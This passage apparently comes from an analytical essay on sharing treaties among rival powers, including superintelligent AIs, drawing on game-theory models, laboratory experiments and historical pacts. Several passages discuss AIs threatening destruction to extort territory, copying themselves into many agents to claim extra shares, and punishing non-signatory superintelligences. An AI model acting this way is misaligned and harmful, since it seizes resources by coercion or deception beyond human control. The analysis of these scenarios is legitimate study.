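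The protective population was stable only when the endowment was above about 26. It also disappeared if roughly a tenth of the strategies' authors cared about total welfare instead of their own payoff. When Glass had all of these welfare-minded authors adopt the same strategy and measured everyone's welfare, Generous ranked eighth of nine, because it gives exploiters an income that conditional sharing takes away.

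Everyone playing Selfish is also an equilibrium of the game, since no single player can gain by changing its strategy. Glass rules out this equilibrium in the population model by assuming that at least a small share of the population always plays each strategy. With linear utility, sharing creates no surplus, so cooperation loses its advantage.

The tournament is good evidence that readable conditional sharers can outperform both unconditional sharers and takers. But the judge always applies the dictator's published text, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. Each strategy is also the dictator exactly as often as the recipient. A player that expected to be the dictator more than 84 per cent of the time would lose by agreeing to share equally in both roles. Glass adds that results from a pool of nine cannot identify the best possible strategy, because for any strategy someone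 could write an opponent that recognises it and treats it badly. Dictators in the game can also only split equally or give nothing. If they could give smaller shares, they could show disapproval with much less loss than by taking everything.

### Making impostors pay

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) includes the impostors that Glass's game leaves out. In its model, a player can propose a commitment to cooperate before a single prisoner's dilemma and pay a setup cost to make it credible. If the other player refuses, the two don't play the game. Anyone who accepts and then defects must compensate the proposer. Fake committers accept and then defect, hoping to profit despite the compensation. Free-riders cooperate when someone else proposes a commitment but never pay to set one up.

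Let b be the benefit that cooperation gives the other player and c its cost to the cooperator. In a population split equally between proposers and any one type of cheat, the proposers earn more if the setup cost is below 2(b − c)/3 and the compensation is at least roughly the setup cost plus c.

The raffle contest fits this model because a promise to share half lowers the promiser's payoff by 12.5 units and raises its rival's by 37.5. The setup cost must therefore be below about 16.7 units. With a setup cost of 5 units, the compensation must be about 17.5, or about 35 if the victim can collect it only half the time. If proposers insist on splitting the setup cost, the limit rises to 2(b − c), or 50 units for the pair, because free-riders must then either contribute or go without a deal.

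Once the compensation is large enough, raising it further makes little difference, so reducing the setup cost helps more. But cheats never disappear permanently. Proposers give way to plain cooperators, who avoid the setup cost. Defectors then exploit the cooperators and take over, until proposers displace them.

The timing of the setup cost also matters. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) compared proposers who pay in advance with those who pay only after the other side has agreed. In single contests, those who pay after agreement can keep defectors out by themselves. For a sharing treaty, paying after agreement would remove the k/25 threshold, because a signatory that met a silent rival would pay nothing.

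When proposers must pay in advance, a population of defectors is also stable, and proposers can keep defectors out only if free-riders are present. Free-riders, which accept commitments but never propose them, lose nothing among defectors, so they can accumulate by chance and give the first proposers someone to deal with. With a setup cost of 5 units in the raffle contest, proposers and free-riders would coexist at a ratio of about four to one. A treaty that anyone can join without helping to draft it might therefore start more easily than one that charges every signatory.

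#### Reputation without compensation

If nobody can collect compensation, a bad reputation might still deter impostors. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2023) models pairs of players who must trust each other before they publicly commit to cooperate. Observers judge how players behave within a commitment and ignore what they do outside one. A player can therefore refuse to deal with a suspected cheat without damaging its own reputation, even if some observers think the suspect is honest. Such disagreements undermined cooperation in earlier models of reputation.

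Impostors enter commitments and then defect, so they soon lose nearly everyone's trust. Krellner and Han find that this loss of trust produces stable cooperation without compensation, even when observers sometimes mistake cooperation for defection. Reputation could therefore protect a treaty that covers many small contests, but it cannot restrain a winner that needs no future partners.

#### Rivals who refuse to sign

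A large group can lose a lot by refusing to play with non-signatories, because one refusal can deprive everyone of the benefit. *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) compares this policy with going ahead and paying to limit what non-signatories receive. Restriction works better in large groups, partly because the signatories share its cost. If signatories can exclude non-signatories completely and the setup cost is negligible, the paper's formula implies that it is worthwhile for a group of 20 to spend up to about three times as much on exclusion as a group of five.

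A sharing treaty can easily exclude non-signatories from the winner's payment, but not so easily from its other benefits. In the raffle contest with three rivals, an outsider gains when the two signatories fight less hard, even though they pay it nothing.

Exclusion can also be profitable in itself. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* found that easy and reliable exclusion can spread even among defectors, since shutting out a defector leaves more for everyone else. Shutting out an honest signatory has the same effect. If four losers are to share 40 units, disqualifying one of them raises the others' shares from 10 to 13.3. The rules therefore have to specify what counts as cheating before anyone knows who will benefit from an accusation.

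### Deciding who may sign, and when

A treaty open to everyone encourages parties that contribute nothing to claim a share. Most of the obvious rules for excluding such parties also exclude someone with a reasonable claim.

#### One claimant under many names

If a treaty among three rivals gives every signatory an equal share, one rival could divide itself into ten agents with the same goal and have each publish the promise. The treaty would then have 12 signatories, and those ten would be due 83 per cent of the prize. Software that can copy itself could do this easily. Signs of the trick include common ownership, identical goals, and a burst of new signatories that bring no new resources.

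The treaty can remove the gain from splitting into several agents by tying each signatory's share to its chance of winning or to the resources it brings. In the raffle model, ten agents that divide one rival's spending between them have the same combined chance as the original, so their combined share would also be the same. But this rule rewards rivals for arming before they sign. The treaty could instead count all agents with the same goal as one party. But then separate groups that happen to want the same thing would have only one claim between them, and anyone could get a second claim by making a copy with a slightly different goal.

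#### Parties that could never have won

A party that has no chance of winning, even if its strongest rivals dropped out, can promise half the prize without ever having to pay. Its promise gives the others no insurance, so a self-interested favourite has no reason to promise it a share in return. If shares were proportional to each party's chance of winning at an agreed date, such a party would automatically get nothing.

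This rule gives the least protection to the parties that need it most. It also gives a strong party a reason to disable a weak one just before the agreed date, and leaves excluded parties with less reason to refrain from sabotaging the contest. Guaranteeing every existing party a minimum share would reduce these dangers, but self-interested signatories would agree to it only if they valued the resulting peace more than what they gave up to provide that minimum.

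Strong agents might have another reason to protect the weak. An agent that is strong among its present rivals may later meet a stronger one, which might judge it by how it had treated weaker agents. Chivalry follows nearly this rule by treating each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer. Protecting the weak would then be in a strong agent's interest as long as a stronger agent with such a rule might exist and could learn what it had done, but an agent certain that nobody stronger exists would not have this reason.

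#### Late signers and early leavers

In the square-root contest, suppose A signs an equal-split treaty early, while B, which may sign at any time, waits for the result and signs only if it has lost. If A wins, it pays B 37.5 units, but if B wins, it keeps everything. A then expects a utility of 6.45, less than the 7.50 it would expect without a treaty, and B expects 8.95. If every rival waited in this way, there would be no treaty.

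A treaty can prevent this by closing while the odds are still uncertain, or by staying open but giving late signers only what their odds justify when they join. In Forethought's two-power model, a power that joins with a 1 per cent chance of winning could expect at most 9 per cent of the total instead of half. Joining would still be worthwhile, but the power would gain nothing by having waited. The parties would need to agree on the odds at each new signing, and a late signer would have a reason to hide bad news about its chances.

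The opposite trick is to sign early and withdraw once victory looks likely. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) modelled players who could accept a commitment and then leave the game without penalty. Players accepted commitments slightly more often when they could leave than when they couldn't, but many of them then left. Cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as commitments reduced payoffs even slightly.

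Rewarding committed players who cooperated made cooperation common again, if the reward was at least about three quarters of what mutual cooperation was worth to each player. When Song and Han also rewarded committed players who left, some players committed, left and collected the reward. A sharing treaty should therefore count withdrawal after the closing date as a breach, and a signatory that leaves should still owe the share it promised if it wins.

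This answer also has a drawback. Song and Han found that rewarding those who left could produce more total welfare when leaving was valuable and the budget for rewards was small. A strict treaty would likewise hold a signatory to terms it had accepted before it understood how much it valued the prize.

#### Claims for agents that do not exist

A closing date excludes anyone who comes into existence later. In *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, 9-tsiak at first rejects the demand to spare civilisations that might produce future superintelligences, arguing that agents that don't exist have no leverage. It adds that an agent strong enough to carry out the threat would already exist and so would gain nothing from it. Its rival answers with the case of Parfit's hitchhiker, and 9-tsiak gives in.

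9-tsiak's first answer is a better rule for a treaty. Somebody could imagine any number of agents, and for each one that wanted a galaxy turned into paperclips, another could want it empty. An imaginary agent's representative can't show that its client would have paid, and would probably control the share itself. A treaty can reject such claims by paying only agents that existed and had published the promise before the closing date.

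But this rule lets the existing powers leave nothing for newcomers, including any AI systems built later. The signatories could set aside a reserve for new agents that meet the conditions. In the square-root example, A and B could reserve up to 12.5 of the 125 units and still prefer an equal split of the rest to the contest. The reserve would come out of the surplus they gain from the treaty, so self-interested signatories would set one aside only if newcomers might later be able to help or harm them.

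### Coalitions that leave

Some signatories may do better by abandoning the others and making a smaller treaty. Consider three rivals for a prize of 100, where A and B each have a 45 per cent chance of winning and C has 10 per cent. Utility is the square root of resources, and losers get nothing without a treaty. An equal split among all three gives each a utility of 5.77. If A and B leave C out and split the prize equally whenever either wins, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × √50, or 6.36. They therefore leave, and C's expected utility falls to 1.

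If the three instead share in proportion to their chances, A and B each get 45 units, for a utility of 6.71, and C gets 10, for a utility of 3.16. No rival or pair of rivals can do better by leaving. A and B would stay even if C got 19 units. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no group would want to abandon. The core here includes some divisions that give C more than its proportional share, but it excludes the equal split.

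Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that Nash bargaining sometimes chooses a division outside the core, which leaves some group with a reason to break away. Whether any stable division exists depends largely on how the remaining parties would respond to a group leaving. If they would each pursue their own interests, two parties that cooperate may harm a third, and there may be no division that satisfies every possible coalition. Treutlein proves that a stable division exists if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others, and if a coalition that leaves must expect the worst response outsiders could make while still using their own resources efficiently.

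A single rival may also leave, hoping the others will keep the treaty without it. In the raffle contest with three equal rivals, the one that leaves gets 44 units instead of 33 if the other two still promise each other half. The treaty could prevent this by taking effect only if all three sign, because a rival that refused would then get 11. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts found in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* that requiring a minimum level of participation can lead players in groups to cooperate.

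Requiring everyone to sign gives each party a veto. In this contest, the last rival to sign could demand up to 77 of the 100 units, because the other two would accept anything above 11 each. Requiring fewer signatures would weaken the veto but make it safer to stay out. The treaty could fix the shares before it opens for signature and forbid the signatories to offer holdouts more. This protects the early signatories if they would let the treaty fail rather than change the shares, but a holdout that doubts they would may still wait for a better offer.

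### Threats to destroy value

A party that cannot win might demand a share in return for not destroying the prize. 9-tsiak opens its negotiation this way, planning weapons that could make whole regions of space useless and threatening to use them unless it gets a large territory of its own.

The value of such a threat depends on technology, as a reader, Luke Perrin, pointed out in a comment on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. If a weaker AI could ruin 99 per cent of a stronger one's star systems, the two might divide everything equally. If it could destroy only its own systems, the stronger AI would be in a much better position and could probably extort resources from it. If it could destroy nothing quickly, it would have no threat and could only use its resources until the stronger AI took them. Another reader thought attack would probably remain easier than defence, because even humans can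 build missiles with hydrogen bombs. If so, threats could become a serious problem for a sharing treaty.

A treaty that rewards threats gives its members a reason to build weapons. Suppose a loser could spend 5 units on a device that can destroy 40 units of the winner's prize, then demand 20 units not to use it. A winner facing one such device would rather pay 20 than lose 40. But a loser that expected the winner to pay would gain 15 units by building the device, so every loser would build one. With five losers, the winner would owe the whole prize of 100.

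If winners always refuse to pay, a loser that expects this would waste 5 units by building the device, so most losers won't build one. Some may build and use it anyway, because they doubt that the winner will refuse or have already committed themselves. In this example, a policy of refusing leaves the winner better off than a policy of paying if fewer than half of losers would still carry out the threat. The winner has to adopt the policy before the losers decide whether to build, and a loser might try to make its own threat irrevocable first, as in other commitment races.

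The treaty therefore needs to distinguish threats from ordinary conflicts. One test is whether an agent would still do the harm if it expected nobody to give in. A rival that fights because it wants the prize would, but one that builds a weapon only to be paid for not using it would not, so the second is making a threat. Signatories could base each party's share on what it would get if all parties simply pursued their own goals, and agree that no party gets a larger share for becoming better at harming the others.

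Treutlein discusses an older bargaining model by Nash that does the opposite. In that model, each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and it may choose something purely to weaken the other side's position. The resulting deal can leave a party worse off than if there had been no bargain and everyone had acted in their own interest, in which case that party should not sign. A treaty that took such threats as its starting point would fail the first condition for any sharing treaty, which is that every party gains.

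Some agents might destroy things without making a threat. A reader called Murphy imagined a superintelligence with badly designed goals, which preferred destroying itself and a large part of the nearby galaxies to surviving in a few star systems. Refusing to give it a share would not deter it, because it really wants the destruction. Winners could lose less by giving it a share than by suffering the damage. But if they do this, ordinary agents have a reason to imitate such agents or build successors like them. Winners would need to inspect an agent's goals and how it came to have them, and an agent that had recently acquired a preference for destruction would deserve nothing.

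Agents that can examine each other closely may also be easier to threaten. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites Kovarik and colleagues, who found that simulation can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. An agent whose code reveals that it would give in to a threat gives others a reason to make one. Signatories should therefore make their refusal to give in to threats as easy to read as their promise to share.

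The treaty can become a threat if its members punish everyone who stays out. The older machine in Alexander's story promises to destroy any superintelligence that has not agreed to its terms, and one reader replied that no sensible AI would let a rival with such a policy keep expanding. A conditional promise does not require such punishment. In the two-party raffle contest, a signatory that refuses to share with a silent rival leaves that rival with 25 units, the same as if nobody had proposed a treaty.

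## Comparing with what people and states have done

Most of the results so far come from models of agents that care only about their own payoffs. People also share out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, so a generous winner in an experiment is weak evidence about what a maximiser would do. Sharing that rises or falls with the incentives as the models predict is stronger evidence, because sympathy alone gives no reason to expect that pattern.

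### Gifts promised before a draw

In *An Experimental Solidarity Game*, Selten and Ockenfels (1995) gave 120 people a choice much like signing a sharing treaty. In groups of three, each player had a two-thirds chance of winning 10 Deutschmarks and otherwise won nothing. Before the draws, each player decided how much they would give a single loser if they won, and how much they would give each of two losers. The procedure hid each player's choices from the other players and from the experimenters.

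The great majority of players in this game were unconditional sharers who promised substantial gifts. A maximiser would have promised nothing, because losers received the gifts regardless of what they themselves had promised, and nobody could reward or punish a winner.

Their gifts also differed from what an insurance treaty would prescribe. Full insurance would leave all three players with equal amounts, so a winner would give 3.33 marks to each loser, and twice as much in total if there were two losers instead of one. The most common type of player, 36 per cent of the sample, gave the same total whether there were one or two losers. Selten and Ockenfels note that ordinary altruism does not easily explain this either. *Self-centered and other-regarding behavior in the solidarity game*, a replication, only partly confirmed the pattern. When the experimenters fixed the group's total winnings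 instead of each winner's, most players no longer gave a fixed total, and the main pattern became giving a fixed proportion.

Players who gave more also expected others to give more. They may have been matching what they expected, as conditional cooperators would, or they may have first decided what to give and then assumed that others were like them, which is close to how an evidential agent treats its own choice.

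Gifts varied with the players' backgrounds. Among men, economics students were more selfish than others. Ockenfels and Weimann (1999), in *Types and patterns*, found that people in eastern Germany behaved more selfishly than people in western Germany, both in this game and in a public goods game. If training and upbringing affect gifts, these results are a poor guide to how much an agent with neither would give.

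Many people in the solidarity game agreed to share their winnings before they knew who would win, so the game cannot show whether they would pay after winning.

### Paying a rival to stay out

Experiments with the raffle contest compare binding and non-binding promises. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had 104 students compete in pairs for a prize of 60 francs, an experimental currency. Each student played 30 rounds of one version of the game, and the anonymous pairs changed every round. In two of the three versions, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest. A player who accepted a binding offer could not fight, but one who accepted a non-binding offer could take the money and fight anyway.

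Two maximisers would each spend 15 francs on the contest and expect to gain 15 from it. So the proposer should offer about 15 if offers are binding and nothing if they aren't.

| | No offers | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | none | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Contests avoided | 0% | 67.5% | 14.4% |
| Average spending per player in a contest | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Joint payoff predicted for maximisers | 30 | 60 | 30 |
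| Actual joint payoff | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Without offers, the players fought so hard that they wasted nearly the whole prize. People therefore have more to gain from avoiding a contest than maximisers would.

Binding offers prevented about two thirds of the contests. The rest went ahead because players rejected offers averaging 23.3 francs, although fighting usually earned them very little. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some players enjoyed winning, or resented an unequal split when the proposer had done nothing to earn the better position. Players accepted 17 per cent of offers below 20 francs, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. At these rates, a proposer could expect about 22 francs from offering 30, but only about 11 from offering 15. Even a selfish proposer should therefore make fairly generous offers to people, because they often reject low ones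 even when they lose money by doing so.

Non-binding offers prevented only one contest in seven. When the offer was between 20 and 40 francs, the recipient stayed out a third of the time. At that rate, a proposer who offered 30 would lose about 6 francs on average, while one who offered nothing and fought would gain about 6. A maximiser would have offered nothing, but more than two thirds of the non-binding offers were above zero.

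These offers still raised the joint payoff by 17.3 francs, and 61 per cent of this gain came from milder contests. Kimbrough and Sheremeta think proposers may have used offers to signal a wish to cooperate. Proposers who made larger offers did spend less on fighting, but the size of the offer had no clear effect on how much recipients spent.

In this design the payment comes before the contest, so the proposer has to trust a paid rival to keep the peace, whereas in a sharing treaty the loser has to trust the winner to pay. People also make advance payments outside the laboratory. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a survey in rural Paraguay in which 42 per cent of households admitted giving gifts to potential thieves, hoping to deter them.

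### Letting a coin decide

Rivals can also avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) let pairs of players toss a fair coin for a prize of 100 francs. If both players agreed to the toss, its result was binding. Otherwise they fought. The experiment had 180 participants, some of whom fought without the option of a coin toss.

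In the nearly equal pairs, the stronger player's spending was one and a half times as effective as the weaker player's, which would give it a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting was then worth 36 francs to the stronger player, less than the 50 it could expect from a coin toss. In the unequal pairs, its spending was four times as effective, so it had an 80 per cent chance of winning and fighting was worth 64 francs. The stronger player in this contest should refuse a fair coin toss if its chance of winning a fight is above about 71 per cent.

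Maximisers would therefore never fight in the nearly equal pairs and always fight in the unequal ones. The actual rates were 40 and 63 per cent. The difference supports the prediction that an equal treaty needs fairly even odds, but it is much smaller than the model predicts, possibly because stronger players had only 14 francs at stake in this choice. In the unequal pairs, they chose to fight more often as the experiment went on, moving closer to the prediction.

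Both kinds of pair still gained from the coin. The amount left after spending on contests rose from 44.9 to 75.8 francs in the nearly equal pairs and from 54.8 to 76.1 francs in the unequal ones.

Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, then removed the binding agreement. A player who lost the toss could still fight for the prize. Fighting was worth 25 francs on average to a maximiser. The 198 participants kept the same partners for 30 rounds and knew when the game would end. In one version every pair had a toss, in another the players chose whether to have one, and in a third a toss cost each of them 5 francs.

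| Rounds 5 to 29 | Toss imposed | Toss optional and free | Toss optional, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players used the coin | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Loser of the toss accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Pair avoided a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |

More than half the time, the losers accepted a payoff of zero. By accepting, a loser gives up about 25 francs now but gains about 25 in every later round, because a fair coin toss is worth 50 to each player and fighting only 25. In a game without a known end, a maximiser would therefore accept if its discount factor was at least a half. With a known last round, a maximiser that loses the toss in that round should fight, because it has no later gains to protect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Kimbrough and colleagues saw behaviour change near the end and left the last round out of their analysis, but most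 of the cooperation had lasted until then. Fear of retaliation, a wish to appear cooperative and real goodwill could all have contributed to it.

The 5-franc cost suggests how a treaty might screen out impostors. Players who paid it were more likely to accept an unfavourable toss, and Kimbrough and colleagues think paying was a believable signal of willingness to cooperate. But so few pairs paid that the cost halved the number of contests avoided. Five pairs in this version never used the coin and still earned more than the 90 francs a round it could have given them, because they spent very little on fighting. A treaty that charges for signing could likewise attract more reliable members but leave out many rivals that would have kept their promises.

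### Repeated sharing without enforcement

Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, tested the theory of self-enforcing insurance more directly. They put 94 students in pairs and gave each student a fixed income every round. One member of each pair, chosen at random, also received 200 units, worth nearly $12. Each then decided how much to give the other. After every round, the pairs had a fixed chance of continuing, either 80 or 90 per cent. Otherwise the students got new partners.

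The experimenters paid each student for only one round, drawn at random at the end. If every round had counted, good and bad luck would have largely averaged out, and the students would have had little reason to insure each other.

Students who received the 200 units gave 23.7 on average when the partnership had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, and 49.5 when the chance was 90 per cent. This is good evidence that repetition itself supports sharing, because sympathy alone would not explain why students gave twice as much when the partnership was likely to last longer.

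Charness and Genicot also measured each student's risk aversion by offering an investment that was equally likely to pay two and a half times the stake or nothing. When lucky, a student who had invested 30 units out of 100 later gave about 26 units more than one who had invested 80. This fits the claim that agents with more sharply diminishing returns gain more from insurance, although cautious people might also differ in other ways.

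They then used these investments to estimate what maximisers would give. With equal fixed incomes, a gift of 100 would leave both members of a pair with the same amount.

| Students | Chance of continuing | Predicted gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| More averse to risk | 80% | 12 | 20 |
| More averse to risk | 90% | 100 | 70 |
| Less averse to risk | 80% | 0 | 15 |
| Less averse to risk | 90% | 31 | 20 |

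The students responded to the incentives in the predicted direction but less strongly than maximisers would. They shared when the model predicted that no sharing could last, and did not share fully when it predicted that full sharing could last. The comparison is rough because Charness and Genicot's estimates treat the investment as a student's only income. Counting what the students expected to earn from the rest of the experiment would have made them appear much more averse to risk and made the predicted gifts larger.

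Lucky students gave an average of 47.5 units when both partners had fixed incomes of 70, but only 34.2 when the fixed incomes were 20 and 120. This contradicted the model's prediction. Charness and Genicot expected larger gifts with unequal incomes because the poorer partner has more to lose if sharing ends. They suggest that equal partners may identify with each other more readily or find it easier to settle on what to give. If rivals resemble people in this respect, those with unequal resources might find a treaty harder to keep than the theory suggests.

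Students who had not received the 200 units often gave a little anyway. These gifts served no purpose as insurance but seem to have worked as signals. For every 10 units that an unlucky partner gave in the first round, students gave about 4.5 units more on average in rounds when they themselves were lucky.

### Insurance between villagers

Economists first used this theory to model villagers, who do share a great deal of risk. In 1994 the economist Robert Townsend reported that in three poor farming villages in southern India, a household's consumption followed the village average and depended little on its own income, illness or unemployment. He still rejected the hypothesis of full insurance, and in one village the landless were less well insured than their neighbours.

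Ligon, Thomas and Worrall asked whether the lack of enforcement could explain the gap. In 2002, they tested their model of voluntary help on data from three Indian villages. The model explained how households' consumption responded to income over time, but not how consumption varied between households.

In northern Nigeria in the 1990s, Christopher Udry found the loan-like help that the model predicts. Borrowers repaid less when they had suffered bad luck and more when the lender had. Villagers also use formal contracts, so they do not rely only on goodwill and future dealings. In *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs*, Dubois, Jullien and Magnac modelled households that combine these contracts with voluntary transfers. Their estimates from villages in Pakistan suggest that households use contracts partly to reduce the temptation to abandon the informal agreements.

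Charness and Genicot describe an experiment by Barr and Genicot in Zimbabwe that comes closer to isolating the effect of commitment. Before choosing a lottery, villagers who already shared risk with each other could form groups to pool their winnings. In some villages members had to split their winnings equally, while in others a member could keep their own winnings without the experimenters telling the rest of the group. When the split was binding, more people joined, the groups were larger and members took bigger risks.

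Visibility alone did not determine the outcome. Barr and Genicot also let some villagers withdraw from their groups in public, and concluded that what people stood to lose by punishing their peers helped to explain the results. Neighbours who see a breach may still prefer to overlook it, much as the victim of a broken treaty may gain by forgiving the winner.

The village evidence supports the theory of repeated sharing, but in conditions that suit it well. The households know each other, deal with each other in many ways and will probably need help again, even after an excellent harvest.

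### Power-sharing pacts

#### Venezuela, 1958

The Punto Fijo pact resembles a sharing treaty more closely than any experiment here. Leaders of three Venezuelan parties (Acción Democrática, COPEI and the Democratic Republican Union) signed it on 31 October 1958, about five weeks before a presidential election. They promised to defend the result against a coup, to carry out a common minimum programme and to give all three parties a place in the government, whoever won. Rómulo Betancourt of Acción Democrática won with about 49 per cent of the vote and appointed ministers from all three.

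The winner had strong reasons to keep this promise. Acción Democrática had governed with large majorities in the 1940s and largely shut out its rivals, until the army overthrew it in 1948. The military dictatorship that followed lasted until January 1958, and officers attempted further coups that year. If Betancourt had kept every post, he would have lost allies he might soon need. Oil revenue also made it easier to satisfy several parties.

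The pact left out the Communist Party, although it had helped to bring down the dictatorship. The communists later joined an armed rebellion, along with a group that had broken away from Acción Democrática. The Democratic Republican Union left the government in 1960 after a dispute over policy towards Cuba, while COPEI stayed until the end of Betancourt's term in 1964.

The promise to share the cabinet therefore held fully for less than two years, but the parties' agreement to respect elections lasted much longer. Acción Democrática and COPEI dominated politics until the 1990s, by which time economic decline and corruption had cost them much of their support. Hugo Chávez campaigned against the system they had built, won the presidency in 1998 and replaced the constitution the next year.

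#### Colombia, 1958 to 1974

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives went further and removed most of the contest between them. Their supporters had fought a civil conflict, La Violencia, that killed perhaps 200,000 people, and both parties had then lost power to a general, Gustavo Rojas Pinilla. The Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo and the Conservative leader Laureano Gómez negotiated an alliance in 1956 and 1957 that became the National Front. The parties split seats in Congress and cabinet posts equally, regardless of voters' preferences, and took turns at the presidency for 16 years.

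Voters wrote the equal division into the constitution in a plebiscite in December 1957, and Congress added the alternating presidency in 1959. Each party also had a veto, because most laws needed a two-thirds majority. These rules made a handover less dangerous, since a party without the presidency still held half the government. The Liberals, who usually got more votes, accepted less than they might have won in open competition, but they avoided a return to civil war and military rule.

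The parties kept to the pact through its final turn. The last president under it, the Conservative Misael Pastrana, had no later turn to lose, but he handed power to a Liberal who won a competitive election in 1974. This is weak evidence against the theory that cooperation breaks down when the last round is known, because both parties expected to compete again and keeping office by force would have been dangerous. They also kept sharing cabinet posts after 1974.

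The National Front greatly reduced the violence between the two parties, but its rules barred every other party from office. Supporters of Rojas avoided this ban by running under the traditional party names, and in 1970 he narrowly lost the presidency amid accusations of fraud. The guerrilla group M-19 named itself after the date of that election. Other guerrilla movements had already formed in the 1960s for several reasons, but the pact gave its opponents few lawful ways to win power.

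#### Spain and Portugal, 1494

In the Treaty of Tordesillas, Castile and Portugal divided new lands before they knew what was there. Ferdinand and Isabella, who ruled Castile and Aragon, signed it with John II of Portugal on 7 June 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. They drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. New lands east of the line would go to Portugal, and those west of it to Castile. Each side promised not to send explorers into the other's half, and to hand over any land its ships found there by chance.

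Nobody knew where the valuable lands were, so each side could accept the line without knowing what it was giving up. In 1500 a Portuguese fleet reached Brazil, part of which lay on Portugal's side. Neither kingdom could safely seize everything, because they shared a border at home and could attack each other's ships. The rulers also swore an oath to keep the treaty, and the pope approved it in 1506.

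Checking was much harder. The two sides planned a joint voyage to mark the line but never made it, and navigators could not measure longitude accurately. After Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, both sides claimed the islands, which were valuable for their spices. Spain gave up its claim in 1529 for 350,000 ducats, although modern measurements put the islands on Portugal's side. Spain later colonised the Philippines in Portugal's half, and Portuguese settlers moved far west of the line in Brazil. In 1750 the two kingdoms abandoned the line in a new treaty that relied mainly on who already held the land.

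France, England and the Netherlands had not signed, and they eventually ignored the division. The people who already lived in these lands had no say, and the signatories treated them as part of what they were dividing. A treaty can therefore reduce conflict between its members while making it easier for them to conquer outsiders.

### How well the predictions hold

Repetition has the best support, because when Charness and Genicot changed the chance of continuing, gifts changed too. The village data fit the same theory, though less completely. Diminishing returns also has fairly good support, since students who disliked risk more shared more, but the model's prediction about unequal incomes failed, which is a reason not to rely on its details. The pacts add little on this point, because their signatories wanted to avoid coups and wars as well as to insure themselves against losing, and three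 cases are too few to separate these motives.

The evidence on visibility is weaker. A costly signal helped players find reliable partners, and Zimbabwean villagers were less willing to pool their winnings when people could defect in secret. But many people in the solidarity game gave even when nobody could see who had given. In none of these cases could participants inspect a rival's future decisions the way one program can read another.

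The most precise predictions were the least accurate, because people sometimes kept promises that a maximiser would have broken and rejected binding offers that a maximiser would have accepted. A treaty among people can therefore survive some gaps in enforcement, but it may also fail because somebody finds the terms insulting. Neither result carries over easily to agents that don't feel bound by their promises or insulted by an offer.

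None of these cases involves a winner that cannot be punished and still has to decide whether to pay. The winners in the solidarity game could not be punished, but they had decided before they won. In the other cases, winners that refused to pay could suffer for it. Lucky students and villagers might need help later, a Venezuelan president could face a coup, and Portugal and Spain could still attack each other.

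An experiment could come closer by letting an anonymous winner decide after a single draw whether to keep a promise to pay the losers. But a winner who paid might have done so out of sympathy, pride in keeping their word, or updateless reasoning. To learn what a maximiser would do, the experimenter would first have to rule out the human motives that a maximiser lacks.
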